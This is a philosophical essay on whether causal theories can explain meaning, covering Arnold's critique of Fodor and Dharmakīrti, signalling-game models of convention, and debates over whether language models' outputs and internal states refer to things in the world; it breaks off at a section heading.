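McDowell thinks we don't need to explain meaning by facts that don't involve meaning. In *Brains, Buddhas, and Believing*, Dan Arnold (2012), a philosopher of religion at the University of Chicago, draws on Kant, Sellars and McDowell to argue for the stronger claim that causes can't explain aboutness even in principle. He directs the argument at both Fodor and Dharmakīrti, although Fodor was a physicalist and Dharmakīrti argued for rebirth.

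We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. Fodor and Dharmakīrti both hold that only what has effects is real.
2. Concepts and claims, considered apart from any particular thinker, have no effects. What moves a person to act is something inside her, which for Fodor is a brain state and for Dharmakīrti a momentary mental event.
3. Both philosophers must therefore explain thought by inner particulars and the causal relations among them.
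4. A judgement takes things to be a certain way and can be a reason for another judgement. Listing the causes and effects of an inner particular doesn't explain how it could do either.
5. Anyone who puts forward a causal account of thought gives reasons for it and wants other people to accept it as true.
6. Stating the account therefore presupposes judging and reasoning, which it was meant to explain.

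Arnold argues in the first four steps that causal theories leave an explanatory gap, and in the last two that they defeat themselves. These objections are independent, since a theory could fail to explain judgement without undermining itself.

In a review of the book, Patrick McAllister reports Arnold's view that Fodor is committed to methodological solipsism once he counts a thought's content among the causes of behaviour. Fodor would then have to explain thought without reference to anything outside the thinker. This is open to question, because his 1990 conditions connect a symbol with things outside the thinker. Function theorists also look beyond the thinker, to the history of her ancestors. Arnold can still ask how falling under the right laws, or having the right history, makes a state a judgement.

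### Seeing trees as cover

In *Reaching Bedrock*, an essay on the book, Arnold illustrates the gap with a stand of maples. One person may see them as firewood, another as attractive landscaping, and a third, who needs to hide, as cover. How she sees the trees affects what she can infer. If they are too sparse to hide her, she has a reason to keep looking. Arnold claims that the light from the trees does not cause the description under which she sees them.

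This seems too strong if it means that causes don't explain the difference between her and the person who sees firewood. The same light reaches both of them, but their aims and pasts differ, and Dharmakīrti's appeal to habits and memory traces already allows for this. Arnold needs only the weaker claim that a full list of these causes would still not explain why the result is the thought *that the trees are poor cover*, from which other conclusions follow. Finnigan considers this Arnold's strongest argument, and doubts that physicalists have a good explanation of how content could arise from neural events that have none.

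She also thinks that Arnold conflates a state's being about something with its having the kind of content that a sentence could state. McDowell, whom Arnold follows, later separated the two, as in his example of a birdwatcher who sees a cardinal without judging that it is one. If a state can be about some trees without being a judgement that they are maples, a causal theorist can first explain how a frog's or a dog's states are about things, and then how people came to make judgements. This seems right, though it helps Dharmakīrti less, because McDowell's birdwatcher already uses concepts in seeing, whereas Dharmakīrti thinks that perception involves no concepts.

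A causal explanation of meaning may still be possible even if nobody has found one. To show that it is impossible in principle, Arnold needs his argument that any such explanation defeats itself by presupposing meaning.

### Using reasons to explain reasoning

Arnold imagines a physicalist who claims that thinking is only a sequence of brain events and that what these events mean is "beside the point". He suggests that Kant would ask how we should understand her wish to persuade us of this. We can make sense of her proposal only by considering the reasons for it. Arnold concludes that nobody can get outside reasoning and explain it as really something else.

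Goodman replies that this argument works against people who deny that reasoning exists, but not against those who say that reasoning is a causal process. Someone who thinks reasoning is causal can consistently say that causes led her to her theory and that the theory is accurate. Goodman adds that we should want our beliefs to be caused by the facts they are about. If a barn is red, we want its redness to cause our belief that it is red, and if our beliefs were independent of such causes, they might as well be random.

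Goodman's reply is convincing. A biologist has to be alive to explain life, but her explanation isn't circular unless it assumes that something was alive to begin with. Likewise, a theorist has to reason to defend a causal account, but the account may mention only causes. Finnigan similarly says that incoherence is less of a threat once we distinguish the content we are explaining from the content of the sentences that explain it.

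Arnold has a good objection to the physicalist he imagined. If the meaning of her thoughts is irrelevant, it is hard to see how she could have come to her theory *because* her evidence supported it. But Fodor doesn't treat meaning as irrelevant. His account of computation is meant to show how a mechanical process can also be rational. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for people who want to do without meaning than for people who want to explain it.

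### Candrakīrti's criticism of Dignāga

Arnold finds support for this part of his argument in Madhyamaka, the Buddhist school of Nāgārjuna. Nāgārjuna argued that nothing has an intrinsic nature, because everything depends on other things. If so, anything a philosopher lists as ultimately real will depend on something else.

Candrakīrti, a seventh-century member of the school, criticised Dignāga's view that perception reaches only bare particulars. Dignāga called these *svalakṣaṇa*, a word that ordinarily means a thing's own defining characteristic. Candrakīrti objected that a characteristic must belong to something, as hardness belongs to earth, and that people ordinarily say they perceive pots. He argued that if Dignāga wanted to describe how people come to know things, he had no good reason to give their words a new sense. Arnold takes this to show that no theory of impersonal particulars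 can replace ordinary talk of people who perceive things and make claims about them, because theorists depend on such talk.

Finnigan doubts that the Madhyamaka arguments were meant to do this. The view Nāgārjuna attacked, that things ultimately have intrinsic natures, is not obviously the opposite of the view Arnold defends. It is also unclear whether Nāgārjuna wanted readers to infer a positive view from his refutations. Some Mādhyamikas, the Prāsaṅgikas, thought one shouldn't draw positive conclusions from refutations, and Tibetan scholars later treated Candrakīrti as the leading Prāsaṅgika. Finnigan would accept Arnold's reading as a reconstruction, but not as a report of what these philosophers explicitly held.

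Goodman also objects that the reading makes Madhyamaka resemble the Pudgalavāda, a Buddhist school that regarded persons as in some sense real. Other Buddhists, including the Mādhyamika Śāntarakṣita, accused that school of misunderstanding the Buddha's teaching that there is no self. These doubts weaken Arnold's claim that he is criticising only one part of the Buddhist tradition, but his argument could be sound even if no Buddhist ever made it.

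### A physical duplicate

Arnold sometimes suggests that people get from perception to judgement through Kant's faculty of spontaneity, which works non-causally. At other times he claims only that thinking has a normative side that causal terms can't capture. Goodman challenges the first suggestion by asking whether an exact physical duplicate of a normal person could lack spontaneity.

Suppose a normal person could have a physical duplicate who lacked spontaneity and couldn't speak or understand anything. The two would have the same brain, so something non-physical would have to be affecting what normal people do, and the laws of physics would be false. If there couldn't be such a duplicate, a person's spontaneity depends entirely on her physical state, and Arnold is a physicalist in a broad sense. Goodman thinks Arnold's view would then look much like Dennett's, which Arnold rejects. Or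 suppose the duplicate lacked spontaneity but talked and acted normally. Spontaneity would then make no difference to what anyone says, including what Arnold says about it.

Arnold's best option is to deny that such a duplicate is possible. His position would then resemble Davidson's anomalous monism. Goodman can fairly call this physicalism, but it doesn't give a causal account of content, so Arnold could accept it and keep his main claim.

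The same is true of Goodman's other example, face-blindness. Some people with head injuries can see a face clearly but can't tell from it that the person is Mary. Goodman points out that they have lost the physical basis for some unconscious processing, not a metaphysical capacity. This is a good reason not to think of spontaneity as a separate faculty that does the recognising. But Arnold agrees that scientists can discover what enables people to think. He denies only that such discoveries explain what thinking is.

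### A child's first language

Arnold also has an objection specific to Dharmakīrti, which he had already raised in *On Semantics and Saṃketa* (2006). *Saṃketa* is the Sanskrit word for a linguistic convention. As Dharmakīrti describes, an adult can adopt someone's convention of calling a sample animal "cow", because she knows what naming is. A child who has no language yet would have to work out that the sound is a name, and that it applies to the animal rather than to its colour or the finger pointing at it.

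Arnold attributes "Augustinian presuppositions" to Dignāga on this point. Augustine remembered learning to talk by noticing which things adults named, and Wittgenstein objected that this describes a child as if she already had a language, only not this one. Sellars gave a similar warning with his example of the adult in the dark forest. As Westerhoff summarises the objection, Dharmakīrti may be able to explain how people acquire new concepts, but not how they acquire their first ones.

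Dharmakīrti could reply that no child is in this position, because a child's mind has no beginning and brings traces of earlier lives with it, presumably including some concepts. But then his theory never explains how a mind without concepts could acquire them. Goodman accepts that Dharmakīrti had no adequate answer, and suggests that this is because Indian philosophers rarely discussed how children learn to speak. He doubts that this failure gives much support to Arnold's Kantian conclusions.

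A modern causal theorist can give a better answer by borrowing Sellars's account of training, in which a child can learn a name without understanding that anyone is teaching it to her. This may explain how children learn to speak, but it relies on adults who already speak a language.

### Śabara and the prairie dogs

Śabara, a fourth-century philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, argued that language never began, because anyone introducing a word would already need words to tell others what it stood for. The conclusion suited his school, which held that the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, had no author and had always existed.

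Arnold doesn't accept the conclusion, since he agrees that language evolved. But he still holds that a speaker and her audience must both have the idea of meaning something before she can give a sound a meaning. He doesn't think evolution's long timescale helps, because it is just as hard to see how someone could have done this in the remote past as today. He concludes that it is "impossible to imagine" beings without language devising the first linguistic conventions.

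Goodman asks us to suppose that prairie dogs can learn by association, for example that a coyote's howl often comes before a coyote. A mutation makes one of them give a distinctive cry of fear whenever it sees a coyote. Its companions learn that the cry means danger and escape more often, so its descendants spread until all prairie dogs give the cry. The same process could produce dozens of signals, although no prairie dog has the concept of meaning.

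Goodman then supposes that the animals can form new concepts by exclusion, as in Dignāga and Dharmakīrti's theory of *apoha*. The animals could form the general concept of a sound, then the narrower concept of a word, and finally the concept of meaning, and teach each one to others by giving examples. He admits that he hasn't explained the origin of grammar.

The first half of the story is a good reply to Śabara, because the cry acquires its use without anyone introducing it. The second half is less convincing. An animal that learns an abstract word from examples has to recognise them as examples of something, and Arnold said a child without language would lack this ability.

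### A game with two lanterns

Westerhoff suggests another reply, based on David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which Arnold doesn't cite. Lewis wanted to explain how people could have a convention without first agreeing on it in words. He used games in which one player sends a signal and another acts on it.

The Philosophers' Magazine describes a version set in the American Revolution. A sexton sees whether the British are invading by land or by sea and hangs out one lantern or two. The colonists see only the lanterns and prepare for a land or sea invasion. The sexton and the colonists each get a payoff of 1 if the colonists prepare for the right invasion, and 0 otherwise.

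Suppose that the two routes are equally likely. The sexton's plan says what he will show in each case, and the colonists' plan says how they will respond. These are the average payoffs, which are the same for both players:

| Sexton's plan | Colonists: one = land, two = sea | Colonists: one = sea, two = land | Colonists: always land | Colonists: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
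| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of plans succeed every time. Philosophers call these pairs signalling systems. Neither is better than the other, so which one the players use is a matter of convention.

Lewis argued that people keep to such a convention because of what they prefer and what they expect one another to do. Arnold could object that expectations are already about something. Westerhoff acknowledges that more discussion is needed on whether Lewis's notions can be put in purely causal terms.

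Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), studied players who have no expectations. In the lantern example, the sexton has one urn for land and one for sea. Each urn starts with two balls, one marked "one lantern" and the other "two lanterns". The colonists have an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". To choose, a player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and puts it back. If the players succeed, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn, and if they fail, they change nothing.

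Suppose that the British first come by sea, the sexton draws "two lanterns" and the colonists draw "sea". The sexton's sea urn now has two "two lanterns" balls and one "one lantern" ball, and the colonists' urn for two lanterns has two "sea" balls and one "land" ball. The chance of success if the British come by sea again has risen from 1/2 to 11/18. The chance if they come by land has fallen to 5/12, because the colonists are now more likely to misread two lanterns. The average of the two chances is 37/72, slightly better than half.

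To see where this leads, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of "one lantern" and "two lanterns" balls in the sexton's land urn, and *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers in his sea urn, each divided by the total number of balls in both urns. Each success adds matching balls for both players, so these four fractions describe the colonists' urns too. Now define

*Q* = *ad* − *bc*.

*Q* is zero when the sexton shows each signal equally often whichever way the British come, so that the lanterns carry no information. The chance of success in the next round is

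1/2 + *Q*² / (2*D*), where *D* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*).

The players therefore never do worse than chance. After the round just described, *Q* is 1/25 and *D* is 36/625, which gives 37/72 again.

Argiento and colleagues proved that the process must end either with *Q* at zero or in one of the two signalling systems, and that *Q* tends on average to move away from zero. Random draws keep moving *Q* off zero, and this tendency then carries it further away, so it doesn't settle there. With probability 1, the proportion of successes approaches 1 as the rounds go on, and the two signalling systems are equally likely to emerge.

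The result doesn't hold for every such game. If one route is more likely than the other, simulations sometimes end with colonists who ignore the lanterns and always prepare for the more likely route. With three states, three signals and three acts, players may end up using one signal for two states and two signals for the third. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can end in such arrangements. Barrett (2006) found that some other learning rules, such as those that also penalise failure, make these arrangements less likely or eliminate them.

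### What the players lack

The lantern game shows that a convention can arise without anyone introducing it. The players don't need the idea of meaning something, or any idea of each other. If Arnold claims that we can't imagine how beings without language could come to share a convention, the proof refutes him for simple signals.

Arnold could answer that the modeller decided which acts count as successes. This reply is weak, because nature can supply the payoffs. A prairie dog that hides from a coyote is more likely to survive, whether or not anyone calls this a success. A stronger reply would be that the players haven't given the lanterns the kind of meaning a sentence has. Two lanterns might mean "they are coming by sea" or "prepare for the sea", and the payoffs are the same on either reading. But this reply concerns only very simple signals, and some function theorists would be content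 to say that the lanterns both describe and direct.

Arnold's better objection rests on the distinction between responding and judging. Even after many rounds, the colonists will occasionally draw "land" when they see two lanterns and prepare for the wrong invasion. This is a failure, but they haven't claimed anything that someone could challenge, and the only thing that changes their behaviour is adding balls to urns. A person who says that the British are coming by sea can withdraw the claim when a scout tells her that the boats are empty. The urn model doesn't explain how creatures that signal come to make and withdraw claims, and Goodman's story about the prairie dogs leaves out the same step.

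In a preprint, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) makes a similar objection to several current theories, including Fodor's language of thought and teleosemantics. Wu thinks their explanations of how representation first arose presuppose a system that already represents. Wu concludes that these theories postpone the question, but does not conclude that it is unanswerable.

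Westerhoff is similarly cautious about Arnold's claim that causal explanation must fail. He notes that scientists have explained the properties of living things by the interactions of lifeless matter, and he doubts that philosophers can settle by argument alone whether reasons reduce to causes. The comparison doesn't make a causal explanation of meaning likely to succeed, since explaining how an organism reproduces never required explaining what makes a claim correct. But it is a fair objection to Arnold's claim that such explanations fail "in principle", because his only argument for this is that they are self-defeating.

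## Whether states learned from text can be about things outside text

Arnold doubted that creatures without language could have started a language. A language model doesn't have to, because it learns from trillions of words that people have written about horses, coconuts and other things. But a model that learns only from text never encounters the things themselves.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never come across a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both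 castaways itself.

Intuitively, the octopus's messages about coconuts mean nothing, however sensible they look to the castaways. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice that the octopus is replying. The question is then whether fluent replies could be about coconuts.

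The octopus illustrates what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His example was someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for the lists of numbers a language model computes. Connecting these lists to other words, a database or stored images doesn't help, since something must still connect those to the world.

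Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Whether a model's printed words are about something is a separate question from whether its internal states are. A bank statement is about someone's money, although nothing inside the printer is about money. Conversely, a frog's visual state may be about a fly, although no croak means "fly".

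### Words with a history

Suppose a student reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before, and what she now believes about him is false, since it was Gödel who proved it. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something about Peano. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses cases like this to argue that a model's words can refer too. The words in a model's input have histories of meaningful use, whereas the octopus argument treats them as mere shapes. If the student can borrow the reference of "Peano" from other people, perhaps a model can as well.

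This argument is about outputs. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that any of the model's activations represents Peano.

The argument that language models can refer by picking up names from text also faces a difficulty from Kripke, whose theory of names inspired it. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be minimal, since many speakers couldn't describe it, and suggest that it is only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

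Other philosophers explain reference without appealing to intention. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a name used by an AI system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that this gives the wrong referent when people share a name, as the millions of people called Muhammad do. If most of the training text containing that name traces back to a famous boxer, then on this proposal a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

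Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that training can take the place of a speaker's intention to use a name as others have used it. On his view, training makes a model apply names as people applied them in the texts it learned from, and this keeps the names' reference constant. He extends the account to some general terms. Samuel Wheeler replies in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025) that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's books without caring what Kant meant by it.

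Wheeler's comparison understates what training preserves. Counting "and" doesn't reveal what Kant thought, but a model that predicts what people write after "Peano" has to learn much of what they believed about him. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which he takes to reproduce published accounts rather than come from introspection. But he is right that preserving a pattern of use is different from trying to preserve a reference. Whether Koch's account needs such an attempt depends on why Kripke required an intention. If he required it only to exclude cases like the aardvark, a mechanism that reliably continues the old use might work just as well.

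Wheeler thinks that a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true sentences. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer even though nobody at the bank has him in mind. This is a plausible account of outputs, but it gives them only derived intentionality, like that of a thermostat's display.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green calls Koch's Kripkean account needlessly controversial and prefers one inspired by J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. Koch has since defended his account. In "Reference without Intentions in Large Language Models" (2025), Jessica Pepp also looks for a kind of reference that doesn't require the model to intend anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye associate her with the view that a model's text has derived meaning,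 much as a photocopy does.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history explains its reference. "Water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same. Mandelkern and Linzen would say this is because only H2O figures in the word's history. Ostertag draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. Being cold might explain why someone ordered soup rather than salad, but not why she ordered food. Similarly, the history of "water" might explain why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, given that it refers to something, without explaining how it refers at all. If so, a model's output could share the history of a human word and still lack whatever else reference requires.

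### A name for something new

Some researchers compare language models to libraries, which store and reproduce what people have written without meaning anything themselves. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this view "bibliotechnism" and test it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). On this view, a model's text has at most derived meaning. One difficulty is that models often produce sentences nobody has written before, though a new sentence could get its meaning from its words, which are usually old.

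The reference of new names is harder to explain. Suppose a model debugging a program finds two faults that nobody has noticed, prints "call the first one Zibbet", and later prints "Zibbet is fixed". Nobody has used "Zibbet" for this fault before, so no chain of earlier speakers connects the name to it. If the model's outputs can still refer to the fault by that name, their reference doesn't all come from the training text.

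A bibliotechnist could say that "Zibbet" gets its reference from the person who reads it. This works if the programmer adopts the name, but "Zibbet is fixed" seems to be true or false before she opens the file. A better answer is that the name gets its reference from the phrase "the first one", whose words, unlike the name, have a history of use. Something still has to determine which fault the phrase refers to, though. Lederman and Mahowald treat successful uses of new names as some evidence that models have representational states of their own. Such states would explain the case, but we would still need to explain how the states that led the model to print the name get their own reference.

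### Whether outputs need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that neither histories nor designers can give a model's output meaning. They argue that words used on a particular occasion have meaning only because of the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have no suitable attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but it is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and naturally takes her to be talking about the cricket bat. Yet what she said seems to be false, and the best explanation is that she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find that what a speaker says with pronouns and words such as "tall" also depends on the speaker's attitudes, and then argue that this dependence is general. Any string of letters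 could belong to many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes must connect it to one of them.

They don't require Sita to think about her intentions. It is enough that she has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and that a thought containing one of them explains why she spoke. They deny that models have anything similar, for three main reasons:

- Before a model processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which often don't match the smallest meaningful parts of words.
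- The model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.

The second reason seems mistaken about how current models work. Millière and Buckner explain that a model begins with one generic list of numbers for each token, but that every later layer adjusts this list based on the surrounding words. The activations for "bat" can therefore differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. Later layers can also combine the parts of a divided word, which weakens the first reason. Millière and Buckner call the inference in the third reason the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

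These replies don't show that models have concepts of bats. But if a model printed "bat" because of an internal state that represented the animal, then by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard it would have much of what they say Sita has. Their argument that the outputs mean nothing therefore depends on what the internal states represent.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against comparing language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning because the machine preserves her text. But a community could have a language with the same grammar as English in which every word means something quite different. If its members had produced exactly the same strings of letters as English speakers, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and print the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to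 patterns of symbols and not to whether anyone could understand them.

A supporter of reference chains can reply that meaning depends on history, so the same output could mean different things in the two communities. The example is a bigger problem for someone who thinks meaning depends only on what happens inside the model. The example is also hard to imagine in detail, because people who talked about different things would presumably write different sentences.

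If a language model's outputs are meaningless, it may seem strange that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might if an ant accidentally traced a sentence in sand. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that bats can, will choose the interpretation that makes the answer useful. But this doesn't explain why the outputs are so often true when people interpret them in the ordinary way. The ant's sentence would be true only by luck, whereas something in the model's training makes it likely to print true sentences about bats.

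### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain this success by attributing functions to a model's internal states. They draw on theories of content in which an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, has the function of doing so, and guides what the system does.

They think it is fairly easy to show that a model's states carry information about the world. Horses affect what people write, which affects the model. This connection is indirect, but so is the connection between enriched uranium and most people's thoughts about it, which depend on what others have told them. It is harder to show that training gives a state the function of carrying information about horses.

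The main objection, which Patrick Butlin raised in 2021, is that if training rewards a model only for predicting text, training seems to select the model's states only for what they indicate about text. For example, many people have written that bats are blind, which is false. When a training text contains this sentence, training still favours a model that gives "blind" a high probability, because the text determines whether the prediction succeeds.

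Coelho Mollo and Millière first appeal to preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers. In one common method, an algorithm then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, while limiting how much the model's behaviour changes. They imagine judges who rank answers solely by truthfulness. Training would then favour states that carry information about the world, because these help the model produce true answers. When the model later gives a false answer, a state may have failed to perform its function, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

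Some philosophers object that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training gave models content, since they are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content. This seems right, since function theorists think the states of a frog's visual system have content, even though it does much less than a language model.

A bigger problem is that judges can reward only what seems true to them. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of answers, one true and one false in each, and choose the true answer 90 times. In the other ten pairs they share a mistake and choose the false answer. Training then favours each of those false answers as much as each true one. All 100 rewards can be explained by what seemed true to the judges, but at most 90 can be explained by what was true.

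This makes the case different from that of the monkeys' alarm calls. False alarms did the monkeys no good, but the model gets its full reward for a convincing falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are trying to reward truth and usually succeed. That shows what the judges want, but not that the model's states have the function of tracking truth rather than the judges' opinions.

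The problem doesn't show that Butlin's objection is right, however, because people's opinions are also outside the text. Even on the less favourable reading, preference training could give a state the function of indicating what the judges would accept, which is a fact about the world. Quentin Ruyant reaches a related conclusion about whole models in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model represents a class of text that its makers count as appropriate and doesn't represent the world directly.

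Developers can also base the reward on what happens in the world. For example, a computer can run a program that a model wrote, and whether the program works doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The argument from preference training is therefore strongest when answers are tested without relying on a person's impression of them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about training on next-token prediction alone. They argue that because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation described than by memorising vast numbers of sentences. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation. They think this happens only in limited domains, such as games with fixed rules, and cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games that seems to track the board.

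Butlin's objection still applies, because if someone had recorded a move wrongly, training would have rewarded the model for predicting the error. Whether this matters depends on how we assign functions. A follower of Neander could say that the state has the function of responding to the recorded moves, since these are all the network detects. A follower of Millikan would ask why the predictions succeeded. In most cases, they succeeded because the state matched the board, which the players looked at when choosing their moves. This explanation works only if there was a board. If a computer generated the records without representing a board, it is less clear what the state would be about.

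Prompts may provide another way for a model's states to be about things outside text. If a user gives a model several colour words, each with the numbers that specify the colour on a screen, the model can often continue the list correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples set a task whose standard of success lies outside language. But the theory requires some kind of selection or learning, and it is doubtful that prompting selects the model's states for anything unless the result affects later training.

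Because the account depends on history, it faces a version of the Swampman case. Suppose someone sets a new model's weights at random and, by coincidence, they match those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the new model's states represent nothing, although it would give the same answers. Similarly, suppose a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as one that has also had preference training. Its states would lack whatever contents the other model's states got from preference training. These verdicts follow from the theory, but they mean that no examination of a model's weights could reveal what its states are about.

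### Meaning as inferential role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a concept's meaning depends on its role, or how it relates to other concepts. On this view, researchers can't tell what a model's states mean just by looking at its training data or objective, and have to examine how the states relate to one another.

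Many human concepts seem to fit this account. Nobody has seen a prime number, and people learn what "prime" means by learning how it relates to "number", "divide" and "factor". The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are hard to distinguish by their causes alone, but their roles differ because someone can draw different conclusions from each. A model can plausibly learn many of these relations from text.

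Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a role isn't enough to give even "and" its meaning. Someone who understands "and" can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and either one from "A and B". But an electrical component can have the same structure, producing a high voltage only if both inputs are high. They conclude that the structure amounts to conjunction only if the items it joins already have contents that can be true or false.

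The difficulty is greater for words that refer to things. For example, north is opposite south, and going clockwise, east comes after north, south after east and west after south. If we swap north with south and east with west, all these relations stay the same, so they don't determine which way north is. Adding that the sun rises in the east may not settle it, because if the model knows "sun" and "rises" only by their relations to other words, someone could try to reinterpret those too. More relations make it harder to find another interpretation that fits, but the relations alone don't determine which interpretation is correct.

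Anders Søgaard has suggested that the patterns among a model's word representations nearly match those among things in perception and the physical world. This structural match might connect roles to the world, but it would have to be the right match, and on Shea's account it would also have to help explain the model's success.

Fodor's objection that no two people draw all the same inferences also applies here, and Piantadosi and Hill can reply, as Sellars could, that similar roles are enough. But they don't claim that roles are enough for reference. They answer the octopus argument by denying that meaning requires reference, so a model's state could have the meaning of "horse" without being about horses. This may be a good account of one part of meaning, but it leaves open what would connect the state to the animals.

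### Fodor's conditions and the word "horse"

Fodor's account doesn't depend on history or inferences, so it gives another way to approach the question. Suppose a model trained only on text has an internal state, H, that occurs whenever the word "horse" appears in its input. Does H meet Fodor's conditions for meaning *horse*?

Horses cause H, but only when someone writes about them. A person sees a horse, types "horse", and H occurs. If she sees a cow at dusk and types "horse" by mistake, the cow causes H too. The cow's effect depends on the horse's, because cows would not lead people to type "horse" if horses didn't. But horses would still lead people to type it if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. So far, H seems to mean *horse* and not *horse or cow*.

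But the word also causes H. If the word stopped causing H, horses would stop causing it too, since they affect the model only through the word. If horses stopped leading people to write "horse", the word would still cause H whenever someone typed it, because the model's weights would be the same. So the link between horses and H depends on the link between the word and H, and not the other way round. By Fodor's conditions, H doesn't mean *horse*, and *the word "horse"* is a better candidate. The same problem arose with the look of a horse.

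The word would never have come to cause H if people hadn't used it for horses, but this dependence lies in the past, like that of Pavlov's bell, so it doesn't count under Fodor's conditions. The history that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on therefore doesn't help meet those conditions.

The verdict is less certain if H responds to more than one word. Perhaps "stallion", the German "Pferd" and a description of an animal that pulls carts also cause H. If each would still cause H even if the others didn't, none of these connections depends on another, and the conditions no longer pick out a single word. Fodor could then reply, as he did about looks, that an open-ended list can't figure in a law. The items on this list are alike in that people use them to write about horses.

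This makes *horse* a more attractive answer, but it doesn't meet the second condition, since each of these expressions would still cause H if horses no longer caused anyone to write. The same objection applied to a person's concept, with the looks of horses in place of the expressions. So if we excuse the failure in the human case because people can detect horses in indefinitely many ways, we need a reason not to excuse it in a model that responds to indefinitely many descriptions. One possible reason is that horses can affect the model only through someone's writing, but Fodor's conditions don't determine whether that matters.

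It is also uncertain whether there is a *law* that horses cause H. Horses cause H only if people notice them, have a word for them and type that word into the machine. Fodor allowed laws that hold only when other things are equal, but he didn't say how much those "other things" can include. He also offered his conditions only as sufficient for meaning, so a state that fails them might still be about horses for some other reason.

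### Models that take images or act

Many current models also take images as input, and some operate software or robots. If a photograph of a horse can cause H without anyone writing the word, H's connection to horses no longer depends entirely on words. The old problem about looks remains, since a picture with the right look would cause H even if horses no longer looked that way. But a person who recognises horses by sight is in much the same position.

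Access to images doesn't by itself give a model's state the function of representing horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with their captions, selects for anything beyond successful matching. In some other systems, developers leave a language model's weights unchanged and add a component that converts images into a form the model can process, so the model's states keep whatever functions they had before.

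The same is true of action. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. RT-2, by contrast, was trained further on robot control. This training favours states that help the robot handle objects, and a robot that reaches for an apple in the wrong place fails to pick it up even if a judge would have approved the plan. For a model that uses software tools, the corresponding question is whether the results of its actions affect its training.

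Reference chains would still matter for models with cameras, because those models could not see Aristotle. New names would matter more, because a model that explores a computer or a building can find things that nobody has described. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what makes the model's word "bat" mean the animal, but a model that reliably responded differently to live bats and cricket bats would come closer to meeting their requirements.

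Actions also help settle which internal state stands for which compass direction. Some philosophers hold that a concept's role includes how it guides action as well as how it is used in reasoning. If a robot's internal states for north and south were swapped, and its states for east and west were swapped too, every relation among the four directions would stay the same, but the robot would drive the wrong way.

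## Experiments on what the internal states of language models track

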